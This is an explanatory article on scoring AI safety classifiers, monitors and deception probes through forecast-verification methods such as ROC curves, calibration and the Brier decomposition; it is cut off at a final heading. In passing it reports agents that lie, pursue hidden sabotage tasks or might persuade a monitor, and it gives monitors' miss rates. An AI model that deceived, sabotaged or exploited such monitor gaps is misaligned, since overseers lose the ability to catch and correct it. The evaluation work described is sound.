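# Evaluating AI safety classifiers through the joint distribution of scores and outcomes

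## Safety classifiers, their errors and how they are scored

A safety classifier scores a user's request, an AI model's answer or an AI agent's action for harm or misbehaviour. An agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools. Developers use these classifiers to block dangerous requests, catch agents that overstep their instructions and look for deception. All classifiers miss some harmful cases and flag some harmless ones, and anyone who relies on one needs to know how often each error happens. Developers usually report one or two summary figures, but they do not all choose the same ones.

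Meteorologists have dealt with a similar problem since the 1880s. They compare forecasts with the weather that followed, which they call forecast verification. A tornado warning can fail in the same two ways as a safety classifier, and tornadoes, like attempts to build a weapon with a chatbot, are rare. Several of the measures that AI developers now report go back to an 1884 argument over tornado forecasts.

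### Refusal classifiers, monitors and deception detectors

Refusal classifiers sit between the user and the model and block requests or answers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, runs them on every request to its Fable 5 model. When the biology classifier fires, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which is weaker at biology, as Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). At launch the classifier blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic accepted the many false alarms because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic and because research on a disease can look much like work on a weapon. In August 2026 it retrained the classifier to let through everyday questions about lab results or symptoms. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still trigger the switch, as do some that are very probably harmless but fall within a safety margin.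 Text the user didn't type can also trigger it, because the checks cover files, web search results and anything else the model reads, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*.

Monitors follow an agent while it works. The monitor that OpenAI offers to software developers, described in *Misalignment monitoring*, reviews the agent's reasoning and actions asynchronously, so an action may already be complete when the flag arrives. The monitor can also stop the conversation. OpenAI tells developers to treat a flag as a reason for review, not as proof that the agent disobeyed. Other monitors check actions before they run. In auto mode, a setting of Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code, a classifier does this for risky actions such as shell commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a fast filter first gives a yes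 or no and leans towards blocking, then a slower stage reasons through whatever the filter flagged. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's commentary, so that the agent cannot persuade it to allow an action.

Deception detectors look for statements that a model makes while it believes the opposite. Some work on text. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of the UK government's AI Security Institute gave a second language model transcripts that included the first model's written reasoning. The second model rated its confidence that the first was lying from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted a rating of 8 or more as a lie.

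Other detectors use the model's activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally as it processes text. The standard tool is the linear probe, a logistic regression on the activations at one layer and one token (a word or piece of a word). The probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the products and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Researchers fit the weights on labelled examples so that deceptive text tends to score high and honest text low.

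The boundaries between these kinds are loose, because the names describe what a system looks for, and systems with different names may use the same method. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained linear and larger probes on 163,016 transcripts labelled for deliberate falsehoods, then used them as monitors to detect sabotage by agents. The refusal system that Anthropic presented in *Next generation constitutional classifiers* also uses a probe, which screens exchanges first and sends only suspicious ones to a stronger classifier.

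### The two-by-two table

All these systems give each case a score. The score is often meant as a probability of harm, but it can be any number that is higher for more suspicious cases, like the judge's grade from 0 to 10. The classifier flags a case if its score is at or above the threshold. The outcome is whether the case really was harmful, deceptive or misaligned under a stated definition. The case is positive if it was and negative if it wasn't. A flagged positive is a hit, a flagged negative is a false alarm, an unflagged positive is a miss, and an unflagged negative is a correct negative.

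The best-known table of this kind comes from Sergeant J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps. From March to May 1884 he forecast, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured tornadoes. The meteorologist Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results, with a forecast of "tornado" in the place of a flag:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
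|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast "tornado" | 28 hits | 72 false alarms | 100 |
| Forecast "no tornado" | 23 misses | 2,680 correct negatives | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

On the reference site *Forecast verification*, meteorologists call the four combinations the joint distribution of forecasts and observations. Dividing each count by 2,803 gives the share of all occasions that fell into that cell. A classifier with a graded score has a larger joint distribution. The judge's grades from 0 to 10 would need eleven rows. To get a two-by-two table from these, someone has to pick a threshold and add up the rows on either side of it.

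The usual measures are ratios of the cells:

| Measure | Meaning | Finley's forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | share of all cases that are positive | 51 / 2,803 = 1.8% |
| Flag rate | share of all cases that the classifier flags | 100 / 2,803 = 3.6% |
| True-positive rate, or recall | share of positive cases that it flags | 28 / 51 = 54.9% |
| False-positive rate | share of negative cases that it flags | 72 / 2,752 = 2.6% |
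| Precision | share of flagged cases that are positive | 28 / 100 = 28% |
| Accuracy | share of all cases that it gets right | 2,708 / 2,803 = 96.6% |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 56 / 151 = 0.37 |

F1 equals twice the hits divided by the sum of the false alarms, the misses and twice the hits. It is high only when precision and recall are both high, and it does not depend on the number of correct negatives.

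The false-positive rate and the precision are easy to confuse because both concern false alarms. Finley forecast a tornado on 72 of the 2,752 occasions without one, a false-positive rate of 2.6%. Those 72 false alarms made up 72% of his 100 tornado forecasts, so his precision was 28%. Meteorologists call the 2.6% the false alarm rate and the 72% the false alarm ratio.

### What the critics made of Finley's 96.6%

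Finley reported an accuracy, or percentage of correct forecasts, of more than 95%. Two months later the geologist G. K. Gilbert pointed out what he called a "serious fallacy". A person who knew nothing about meteorology and said "no tornado" on all 2,803 occasions would have been right 2,752 times, an accuracy of 98.2%.

The constant forecast makes 51 errors, one for each tornado. Finley made 95, of which 23 were misses and 72 were false alarms. Compared with the constant forecast, his 100 tornado forecasts corrected 28 errors and introduced 72 new ones. Accuracy weights a missed tornado and a needless warning equally, so a warning improves it only if the warning is more likely than not to come true. When positives are rare, even a useful forecaster may seldom be able to issue such a warning. The same is true of a safety classifier, so high accuracy on rare harms is almost no evidence that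 it works well.

Gilbert proposed leaving out the correct negatives and dividing the hits by the number of occasions on which a tornado was forecast or occurred, which gives 28 / 123, or 0.228. He then corrected for chance by subtracting the roughly 1.8 hits expected from 100 random tornado forecasts from both the numerator and the denominator, which gives 0.216.

In November 1884 the philosopher and logician C. S. Peirce proposed a different measure. He imagined that an infallible forecaster had made some of the predictions and a random one the rest, and he measured success by the infallible forecaster's share. That share equals the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which is 0.523 for Finley. In December the mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed a measure that gave Finley 0.142. It multiplies Peirce's difference by the difference between the percentage of "tornado" forecasts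 that were followed by tornadoes (28.0%) and the percentage of other forecasts that were (0.9%).

Within six months, Finley's table had produced scores of 0.966, 0.228, 0.216, 0.523 and 0.142, all computed correctly. They differ because the formulas weight misses and false alarms differently and account for chance in different ways. Murphy found that later meteorologists reinvented most of these measures, often under new names and without knowing of the originals.

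In 1893 the German meteorologist Wladimir Köppen went further. He thought that no single number could express the worth of a set of predictions, any more than it could express the worth of a person or a nation. He preferred to print the table showing what weather had followed each kind of forecast. Nearly a century later, Murphy and Robert Winkler built a general framework on the same idea.

### Moving the threshold

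Finley said yes or no, so his record contains one table. A classifier with a graded score contains many, one for each threshold. Suppose that a judge grades ten transcripts from 0 to 10. Four of them contain lies, and these receive the grades 9, 8, 6 and 3. The six honest ones receive 7, 5, 4, 2, 1 and 0. Three possible thresholds give these results:

| Threshold | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Precision | Accuracy | F1 |
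|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 50% | 0% | 100% | 80% | 0.67 |
| 6 | 75% | 17% | 75% | 80% | 0.75 |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 57% | 70% | 0.73 |

Every row uses the same judge and the same grades. A lower threshold catches more lies but raises more false alarms. The first two rows have the same accuracy, though one has two misses and the other has one miss and one false alarm.

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true-positive rate on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate on the horizontal axis at every threshold. A threshold above every score flags nothing, so the curve starts at the bottom left corner. As the threshold falls, the curve moves up for each lie flagged and right for each honest transcript flagged, until everything is flagged and it reaches the top right corner. Scores unrelated to the truth give, on average, the diagonal between these corners. Finley's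 forecasts give a single point, with a false-positive rate of 2.6% and a true-positive rate of 54.9%. Peirce's measure is the height of that point above the diagonal.

The area under the ROC curve, or AUROC, summarizes the curve in one number. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 1, and a ranking no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5. In the example, the lie has the higher grade in 20 of the 24 possible pairs of a lie and an honest transcript, so the AUROC is 0.83.

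Anthropic's tests of auto mode show the same trade-off in a real system. The fast first filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With the slower stage added, the system blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of dangerous ones. Adding a stage changes the procedure and not just the threshold, but like a higher threshold, it moves the system left and down on the axes of the ROC curve. The 17% is a rough figure because Anthropic had only 52 real dangerous actions to test on, so nine misses would produce it.

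A small error in setting the threshold can greatly change a classifier's measured detection rate. Cooney and colleagues repeated a 2025 experiment in which a linear probe had caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1%. They found that the released code did not set the threshold as the original paper described. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

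Where to set the threshold depends on how harmful each kind of error is. Nichols, a contributor to the Finley debate, argued in 1890 that a probability too small to justify an ordinary forecast of rain might well justify a tornado warning. Peirce had already written a formula for the average profit per prediction.

### Which figure to judge by

Developers publish figures that cover different parts of the two-by-two table, but none of the following figures includes the misses. Anthropic reported that its August update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, which is a change in the flag rate. The company checked that the new classifier still generally fired on harmful requests, but it gave no miss rate, and a lower flag rate could in principle come from fewer false alarms or from more misses. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham et al., 2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production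 traffic, which is also a flag rate. OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months and tens of millions of runs, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand, and many of those alerts came from staff who were deliberately testing the system.

Other figures give only true-positive rates. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers one dangerous command each, among ordinary requests for permission. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier stopped 937, or 89%. The classifier did far better on this measure, but a system that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

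Papers on deception detectors tend to report the AUROC as their main result. On SHADE-Arena, a set of tests in which an agent pursues a hidden task alongside its official one, Hollinsworth and colleagues report an AUROC of 98.7% for their probes and 97.7% for the strongest monitor that reads only the agent's visible actions. These differ by only one point, but with thresholds set to a false-positive rate of 1%, a probe on one of the agents flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps taken after the hidden task began than a text monitor did. *AgentDecept* (2026) reports that a probe with an AUROC of 0.979 caught only 18.9% of falsifying runs at the same false-positive rate.

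Researchers disagree about how to judge a safety classifier. Some use a single ranking number, usually the AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold and so lets them compare detectors that different users will set differently. Others prefer the pair of error rates at the threshold in use, since those are the errors that will affect people. Researchers in forecast verification keep the full joint distribution of scores and outcomes. An analyst can compute both of the other measures from it, and can also check whether cases with a score of 0.9 turn out harmful nine times in ten. But this requires estimating the frequency of harm at every score level, which is hard with few harmful cases, and Anthropic had only 52 dangerous actions to work with.

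## The case for reporting the whole joint distribution

According to Murphy, Peirce based his 1884 measure on the assumption that two forecasting methods are equally successful if they produce the same numbers of hits, false alarms, misses and correct negatives in the long run. In *A general framework for forecast verification*, Murphy and Winkler (1987) used the joint distribution of forecasts and observations as the starting point for judging all kinds of forecasts.

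In the usual notation, f is the forecast and x is what happened. For a safety classifier, f is the score, and x is 1 for a harmful case and 0 for a benign one. The joint distribution p(f, x) gives the share of all cases that had score f and outcome x. According to Brooks and Doswell (1996), in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, the joint distribution contains everything relevant to forecast quality except timing. For example, it doesn't distinguish ten misses in one afternoon from ten misses spread over a year.

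The main argument for reporting the joint distribution of scores and outcomes, p(f, x), is that readers can use it to calculate any of the usual measures, including those the developer left out. They can't recover the distribution from the AUROC alone, because many different distributions have the same AUROC.

Suppose that a classifier scores 10,000 exchanges between people and a chatbot, and that 100 of them are harmful. To keep the table small, this classifier gives only three scores:

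| Score | Harmful | Benign | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 270 | 300 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 9,590 | 9,600 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Dividing the six inner counts by 10,000 gives p(f, x). For example, the share of exchanges that scored 0.9 and were harmful is 0.006. The six shares add up to 1, so any five determine the sixth, and five numbers fully describe the classifier's performance on these exchanges. Finley's two-by-two table requires three numbers. Brown (2002), in *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, counts 25 numbers for a forecaster who chooses among 13 probabilities of rain.

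A long list of joint probabilities is hard to read, so Murphy and Winkler split each one into two factors. The probability that two things occur together is the probability of one of them, multiplied by the probability of the other given that one. The calculation can start from the score or from the outcome:

- The calibration–refinement factorization starts from the score: p(f, x) = p(x|f) × p(f).
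- The likelihood–base rate factorization starts from the outcome: p(f, x) = p(f|x) × p(x).

### Starting from the score

The calibration–refinement factorization describes the table row by row. The factor p(f) is the share of exchanges that received each score, and p(x|f) is how often exchanges with that score turned out harmful or benign.

| Score | Share of exchanges with this score | Share of these that were harmful |
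|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 60 / 100 = 60% |
| 0.3 | 3% | 30 / 300 = 10% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 10 / 9,600 = 0.1% |

Multiplying across a row recovers the joint distribution. For the top row, 0.01 × 0.60 is 0.006, as before.

A reviewer who reads flagged exchanges needs the last column, because it gives the chance that an exchange with a given score is harmful. It also shows that this classifier is badly calibrated. Only 60% of the exchanges that scored 0.9 were harmful, and only 10% of those that scored 0.3. Even the lowest score is about ten times too high. The average score over all 10,000 exchanges is 0.028, almost three times the true share of harmful ones. The reviewer can still use the scores by reading 0.9 as 0.6 and 0.3 as 0.1.

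The middle column describes refinement, which many meteorologists call sharpness. It depends only on the scores, so a developer can compute it from ordinary traffic before checking any outcomes. A company that uses the classifier can also use it to see how much traffic a blocking rule would stop. Blocking every exchange with a score of 0.9 would stop 1% of traffic, and blocking those with scores of 0.3 or higher would stop 4%.

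Scores that range widely can still be inaccurate. *Survey of Common Verification Methods in Meteorology* (Stanski, Wilson and Burrows, 1989), a manual for Canada's weather service, describes sharpness as the tendency to "go out on a limb", whether or not the forecast is right. A classifier that gives only 0 or 1 is as sharp as possible but could still be wrong every time.

In *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts*, Bickel and Kim (2008) applied this factorization to the channel's rain probabilities for 42 places over 14 months, using official rainfall records as the outcomes. The same-day forecasts gave a 20% chance of rain 4,930 times, and it rained on only 5.5% of those occasions. Forecasts from 40% to 90% were accurate enough to take at face value. On average, the same-day forecasts were about five percentage points too high, but that average doesn't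 show that the problem was in the low forecasts.

The researchers suspected the forecasters' software. Forecasters edited the description of the weather, for instance from "partly cloudy" to "isolated thunder", rather than the probability itself, and an algorithm then changed the probability to match. Separately, the refinement distribution showed that forecasts for eight days ahead gave a 60% chance 4,082 times but a 50% chance only 95 times, an oddity that can be seen without knowing whether it rained.

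### Starting from the outcome

The likelihood–base rate factorization splits the joint distribution by column. The factor p(x) is the base rate, here 1% harmful and 99% benign, and p(f|x) is the distribution of scores among the harmful exchanges and, separately, among the benign ones.

| Score | Share of harmful exchanges | Share of benign exchanges | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60% | 0.40% | 148.5 |
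| 0.3 | 30% | 2.73% | 11 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 96.87% | 0.10 |

Discrimination is the difference between the score distributions for harmful and benign exchanges. If the two were identical, the score would carry no information about harm. The likelihood ratio for a given score is the share of harmful exchanges that received it divided by the share of benign exchanges that did. It measures how strongly that score counts as evidence of harm. A score of 0.9 is 148.5 times as common among harmful exchanges as among benign ones.

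The likelihood ratios also connect the two factorizations. Before the score is known, the odds that an exchange is harmful are 100 to 9,900, or 1 to 99. By Bayes' theorem, multiplying these odds by a score's likelihood ratio gives the odds of harm at that score. For a score of 0.9, the odds are 148.5 to 99, or 3 to 2, which is a probability of 60%, as in the earlier table. For a score of 0.3, they are 11 to 99, or 1 to 9, which is 10%.

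A developer who wants to improve the classifier learns most from the bottom row. Ten of the 100 harmful exchanges received 0.01, the same score as almost all the benign ones. No threshold can catch these ten without flagging everything. The developer has to read them, work out what they have in common and change the classifier or its training data.

The AUROC comes entirely from this factorization and does not involve the base rate. There are 100 × 9,900 = 990,000 ways to pair a harmful exchange with a benign one:

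- The 60 harmful exchanges at 0.9 outscore the 9,860 benign ones below them, which makes 591,600 pairs.
- The 30 at 0.3 outscore the 9,590 benign ones at 0.01, which makes 287,700 pairs.
- The two exchanges have the same score in 106,400 pairs, and each of these counts as half.

The total is 932,500, and dividing it by 990,000 gives an AUROC of 0.942. That is 0.058 below a perfect score, and the ten harmful exchanges in the bottom row account for about nine tenths of the shortfall. The AUROC alone doesn't show this, because the same shortfall could come from many harmful exchanges that each rank a little too low, and the developer would then have a different problem to solve.

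The true-positive and false-positive rates are also calculated separately for harmful and benign exchanges. With the threshold at 0.9, the classifier catches 60% of harmful exchanges and flags 0.4% of benign ones. At 0.3, the figures are 90% and 3.1%. Anthropic's error rates for Claude Code's auto mode are of the same type, so without the base rate a reader can't work out what share of the blocked actions were dangerous.

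### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score summarizes the whole joint distribution in one number and, unlike most summaries, can be split into parts with separate meanings. It is the mean squared difference between score and outcome, so lower is better. A harmful exchange with a score of 0.9 contributes (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and a benign one with the same score contributes 0.9² = 0.81. The contributions of all 10,000 exchanges add up to 82.76, so the Brier score is 0.0083.

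If q is the share of exchanges with score f that were harmful, the average squared error at that score is q(1 − f)² + (1 − q)f², which equals q(1 − q) + (f − q)². The second term is the squared gap between the score and the observed frequency of harm, and its average over all exchanges is the calibration error.

What remains is the average of q(1 − q), the variation in outcomes among exchanges with the same score. Let b stand for the base rate. The overall variation in outcomes is b(1 − b), and the remaining term equals this minus the average of (q − b)². That average is the resolution, which is large when the frequency of harm differs greatly from one score to another. Therefore:

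Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + calibration error

Uncertainty is b(1 − b), or 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The other two terms come from the rows of the table:

| Score | Contribution to resolution | Contribution to calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 × (0.60 − 0.01)² = 0.00348 | 0.01 × (0.90 − 0.60)² = 0.00090 |
| 0.3 | 0.03 × (0.10 − 0.01)² = 0.00024 | 0.03 × (0.30 − 0.10)² = 0.00120 |
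| 0.01 | 0.96 × (0.001 − 0.01)² = 0.00008 | 0.96 × (0.01 − 0.001)² = 0.00008 |
| Total | 0.0038 | 0.0022 |

The result is 0.0099 (uncertainty) − 0.0038 (resolution) + 0.0022 (calibration error) = 0.0083. Uncertainty depends only on the sample of exchanges, so no classifier can change it. Resolution rewards a classifier for sorting exchanges into groups with different rates of harm, and the 100 exchanges scored 0.9 account for over 90% of it. Calibration error penalizes scores that differ from the actual rate of harm in their group.

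The penalty is the easiest part to remove. If the developer replaces the scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.01 with 0.6, 0.1 and 0.001, the calibration error on these exchanges disappears and the Brier score falls to 0.0061, without retraining the classifier. The AUROC is still 0.942 because the exchanges stay in the same order.

A classifier that gives every exchange a score of 0.01 is perfectly calibrated, because exactly 1% of the exchanges are harmful, but it can't distinguish harmful exchanges from harmless ones. It has no resolution because all the exchanges are in one row, and its AUROC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie. Its Brier score equals the uncertainty, 0.0099. Meteorologists call this the climatological forecast, which gives the long-term average every day. Stanski and colleagues use it as their example of high reliability (their word for calibration) with low resolution.

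If we judged by calibration alone, we would prefer the constant classifier to the one that puts 60 of the 100 harmful exchanges in its top row. Stanski and colleagues also describe the reverse case, a forecaster with poor calibration but high resolution. It rains 70% of the time when this forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, and 20% of the time when the forecaster gives a 90% chance. Anyone who took the forecasts literally would do badly, but a user who knew the true frequencies could still use the forecasts to plan.

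Two classifiers can also have the same Brier score for opposite reasons. One might give a score of 0.24 to 300 exchanges, 72 of them harmful, and a score of 0.003 to the other 9,700, 28 of them harmful. Its calibration error is practically zero and its resolution is 0.0016, so its Brier score is also 0.0083. It never identifies a group of exchanges in which harm is more likely than not. Its developer needs a classifier that better separates harmful exchanges from benign ones, whereas the developer of the three-score classifier could get a large improvement just by correcting the scores.

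The method extends beyond yes-or-no outcomes and the Brier score. In *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle*, Pohle (2020) derived a general version for all types of forecasts and applied it to economic forecasts, including some from the Bank of England. In his account, an accurate forecast is free of systematic mistakes and highly informative.

### Temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City

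Brooks and Doswell tested whether all this detail was worth the effort. They took 590 forecasts of the day's high temperature in Oklahoma City from 1993 and 1994 and evaluated them first with the usual averages and then with the joint distribution. Two sets of forecasts came from computer models called the LFM and the NGM, after statistical adjustment. A third was the average of those two, and a fourth came from human forecasters at the local office of the National Weather Service. The usual averages, in degrees Fahrenheit, were as follows:

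| | LFM | NGM | Average of the two | Human forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | +0.15 | −0.62 | −0.22 | +0.49 |
| Mean absolute error | 3.35 | 3.38 | 3.04 | 2.80 |
| Root-mean-square error | 4.48 | 4.37 | 4.04 | 3.80 |

These figures suggest that the NGM's forecasts were slightly too cold, that the human forecasters' were slightly too warm, and that the humans were the most accurate by a small margin. It's unclear which computer model was better, because the LFM had the smaller mean absolute error but the NGM had the smaller root-mean-square error, which penalizes large errors more heavily.

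Murphy warned in 1991 that reducing a complex set of forecasts and observations to one or a few measures could lead to "erroneous conclusions" about how good forecasting systems are, individually and compared with each other. Glenn Brier, after whom the Brier score is named, had objected to the insistence on a single index as early as 1948.

Counting errors by size showed a pattern that the averages did not. The NGM's forecasts were too cold on average, as were 64% of those that missed by five degrees or less. But of the 14 forecasts that missed by more than ten degrees, 11 were too warm. A forecaster who added half a degree every day to correct for the cold average would have made most of these largest errors slightly worse.

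Brooks and Doswell built the joint distribution by tabulating the forecast change from the previous day's temperature against the actual change, in steps of five degrees. All the systems forecast too few extreme changes. The temperature rose or fell by 18 degrees or more on 42 days, but the LFM forecast such a change only 21 times, the humans 30 times and the NGM 34 times. The two error measures disagreed because the LFM did poorly on those days. On the 30 days of extreme cooling, its mean absolute error was 7.4 degrees, compared with 6.1 for the NGM.

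The table also showed where the NGM's cold bias occurred. The model forecast a cooling of about five degrees 134 times, and on 71 of those occasions (53%) the temperature stayed about the same. For most other forecast values, the most common outcome matched the forecast.

The shortage of extreme forecasts looked more serious under one factorization than the other. The LFM forecast a drop of 23 degrees or more six times and was right five times, so a user who received such a forecast had good reason to trust it. But there were 14 such drops, and those five were the only ones it had forecast. Brooks and Doswell noted that meteorologists had paid less attention to p(f|x) than to p(x|f), perhaps because they thought of verification as waiting to see what followed a forecast. Similarly, a team that evaluates a safety classifier only by reading what it flagged won't see what it should have flagged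 but didn't.

Brooks and Doswell also used the table to measure what the human forecasters added. On average the humans beat the combined computer forecast by only a quarter of a degree, which hardly matters to most people. On days of moderate cooling they did worse, with a mean absolute error of 3.44 degrees against 3.19, because they tended to forecast too warm. Subtracting their average bias of 0.49 degrees removed the difference. On days of extreme change they were much better at avoiding very large errors. They underestimated the change by more than 12 degrees only once, while each computer forecast did so five or six times.

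In Brooks and Doswell's view, the human forecasters made an important difference on about five days. That is too few out of 590 to show in the averages, but it is a sizeable share of the 42 days on which the weather changed sharply. Harmful exchanges are also a small share of a safety classifier's traffic, so an improvement that matters only for them will barely move an average over all traffic.

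### Poor scores with good information, and the reverse

Wilks (2000), in *Diagnostic Verification of the Climate Prediction Center Long-Lead Outlooks, 1995–98*, found that the center's forecasts were much more informative than their overall score suggested. The center, a US government agency, issued probabilities that the coming months would be unusually cold, near normal or unusually warm, and similar probabilities for rainfall. It defined the three categories so that each had occurred a third of the time between 1961 and 1990. The usual skill score, based on an extension of the Brier score to more than two categories, showed hardly any improvement over always giving each category a probability of one third.

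The joint distribution showed that the center's forecasters could distinguish more likely from less likely outcomes, but that their probabilities were biased. They had not allowed for 1995 to 1998 being warmer and wetter than the reference period, so their probabilities of warm and wet conditions were much too low. This constant error accounted for a large part of their low score. But when they gave warmth a higher probability, it did occur more often, even for forecasts a year ahead. The rainfall forecasts had similar resolution for the first few months.

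In *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Brown gives a smaller example in which which forecasts look better depends on the measure. Two experienced forecasters estimated the probability that ice would form on aircraft near several large US cities. For outlooks 12 to 18 hours ahead, their average probability was 0.52, and icing occurred 52% of the time. For short-term forecasts, 1 to 8 hours ahead, the average was 0.46 but icing occurred only 35% of the time, so the outlooks were better when judged by bias.

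Brown also measured discrimination by comparing the average forecast probability when icing followed with the average when it did not. These averages were 0.59 and 0.45 for the outlooks, and 0.66 and 0.37 for the short-term forecasts, a gap about twice as large. For the worked classifier, the averages are 0.63 for harmful exchanges and 0.02 for benign ones.

The official US rain forecasts had the opposite pattern to the climate outlooks. In *Diagnostic verification of probability forecasts* (1992), Murphy and Winkler reported that these forecasts were relatively well calibrated and unbiased but fell somewhat short in refinement, resolution and discrimination. The forecasters needed better information about whether it would rain, since recalibrating the stated probabilities would have improved the forecasts little.

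### One number for managers

One obvious objection to reporting the whole joint distribution is that few people want to read a table. Stanski and colleagues took this seriously because Canada's weather service had been using verification to justify its budget to Parliament since 1871. They distinguished administrative verification, for tracking whether forecasts are improving and judging whether a new computer is worth buying, from scientific verification, for finding faults that someone can fix. Administrators want as few numbers as possible, and some had asked for a single number to cover every forecast the service issued.

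The manual does not object to summary scores as such, but describes them as oversold. A summary can show that one model is slightly better on average, but not when to prefer the other one. It also depends on how events are weighted. A simple average weights every event equally, and Stanski and colleagues called the choice of better weights an unsolved problem. In the worked example, 96% of exchanges are in the bottom row and almost all of those are benign, so a simple average gives most of its weight to benign exchanges.

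A report can include both the table and a summary. The counts for the three-score classifier take up four lines, and ten bands of scores would fit on half a page. A manager can then look at the AUROC, while a reviewer who wants more detail can look up the outcomes for cases that scored 0.3.

Some comparisons don't require the whole joint distribution. Brown explains that with yes-or-no forecasts, certain pairs of measures, such as the true-positive and false-positive rates, can show that every user would prefer one system to another, however they weigh false alarms against misses. She adds that such a combination is difficult to find for graded scores.

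The joint distribution also leaves out how much each error matters. Brooks and Doswell, following Murphy, separate a forecast's quality, which is its correspondence with what happened, from its value, which depends on what people do with it. But a company that knows how bad each kind of error is can use the table to choose a threshold, which it couldn't do with the AUROC of 0.942 alone. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.3 catches 30 more harmful exchanges and flags 270 more benign ones, so it is worthwhile if a miss is more than nine times as bad as a false alarm.

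Describing the joint distribution in more detail requires more data. Brooks and Doswell would have needed 5,328 numbers to describe one system's forecasts degree by degree, far more than 590 days of data could support. They reduced this to 120 by using five-degree steps and grouping the largest changes together, but still warned that conclusions about the rarest changes depended on small samples.

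## The case for a single ranking score

The joint distribution is useful for understanding one classifier, but a researcher choosing among many needs to rank them. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) tested seven kinds of probe on four sets of lies, using activations from two depths of a language model. It gave the AUROC for each of the 56 combinations, so readers could compare the probes without working through a table of scores and outcomes for each.

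Hand is the best-known critic of the AUROC, but his *Measuring classifier performance* (2009) begins with its merits. It is a single number, which makes comparisons simple, and it requires no choice of threshold or error costs, so two researchers with the same data get the same result. It also has an intuitive meaning, as the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2013) estimated that by 2012 more than 6,000 scientific papers a year used it.

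### Rarer harm and rescaled scores

The AUROC depends only on p(f|x), so it does not change when only the base rate does. Suppose harm becomes ten times rarer for the three-score classifier from the previous section, but the harmful exchanges keep the same mix of scores, with six scoring 0.9, three scoring 0.3 and one scoring 0.01. There are now a tenth as many pairs of a harmful and a benign exchange, and a tenth as many in which the harmful one scores higher, so the AUROC is still 0.942.

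Prati and Johari (2026), in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking*, prove that the AUROC, like the true-positive and false-positive rates, does not depend on the proportion of each class in the test, as long as the scores within each class keep the same distribution. The Brier score does depend on that proportion. A researcher can therefore compare the AUROC from a test with 50% lies with the AUROC from a test with 10% lies, provided that both tests contain the same kinds of lies and honest answers.

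The AUROC also stays the same under any increasing transformation of the scores, because it depends only on their order. We can therefore compare detectors without converting their scores to a common scale. This is useful because detectors have no common unit, and some probes give scores with no fixed limits.

F1, another popular single score, changes with the base rate. A classifier that flags everything has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate p, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). This useless classifier has an F1 of 0.67 on a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases and 0.02 on a test with 1% harmful cases, while its AUROC is 0.5 on both.

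The effect is large enough to matter for published results. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026), in *TWGuard*, adapted Meta's Llama Guard 3, a classifier for harmful prompts, to the language and culture of Taiwan. In their data pool 7.18% of prompts were unsafe, which they describe as close to the rate in real conversations, but they raised the share to 20% for the test. F1 rose from 0.68 for the original classifier to 0.97 for the adapted one. If both classifiers keep the error rates that they had on this test, their F1 at other base rates is as follows:

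| Base rate | Flag everything | Llama Guard 3 | TWGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.97 |
| 20% (the test) | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| 7.18% (the data pool) | 0.13 | 0.59 | 0.96 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.88 |

On a balanced test, Llama Guard 3 would hardly beat a rule that blocks every prompt. TWGuard's F1 would fall less because it raised only one false alarm on 532 safe prompts, though a false-alarm rate based on one error is uncertain.

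Chu and colleagues also report the area under the precision–recall curve, which plots precision against recall at every threshold. They chose this measure because it does not depend on any one threshold. However, it does depend on the base rate. A random ranking has an expected precision of about the base rate at every threshold, so its area is about 0.20 on their test and would be about 0.07 on their data pool. For the three-score classifier, a common estimate of the area, which weights the precision at each threshold by the recall gained there, is 0.43 at the original base rate of 1% and 0.94 if half the exchanges are harmful.

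These changes in F1 are real, because precision falls when harm becomes rarer, and a reviewer who reads the flagged cases will notice. But F1 depends on the mix of cases in the test as well as on the classifier, so a difference between the F1 scores in two papers may come from different mixes of cases.

### What the activations encode

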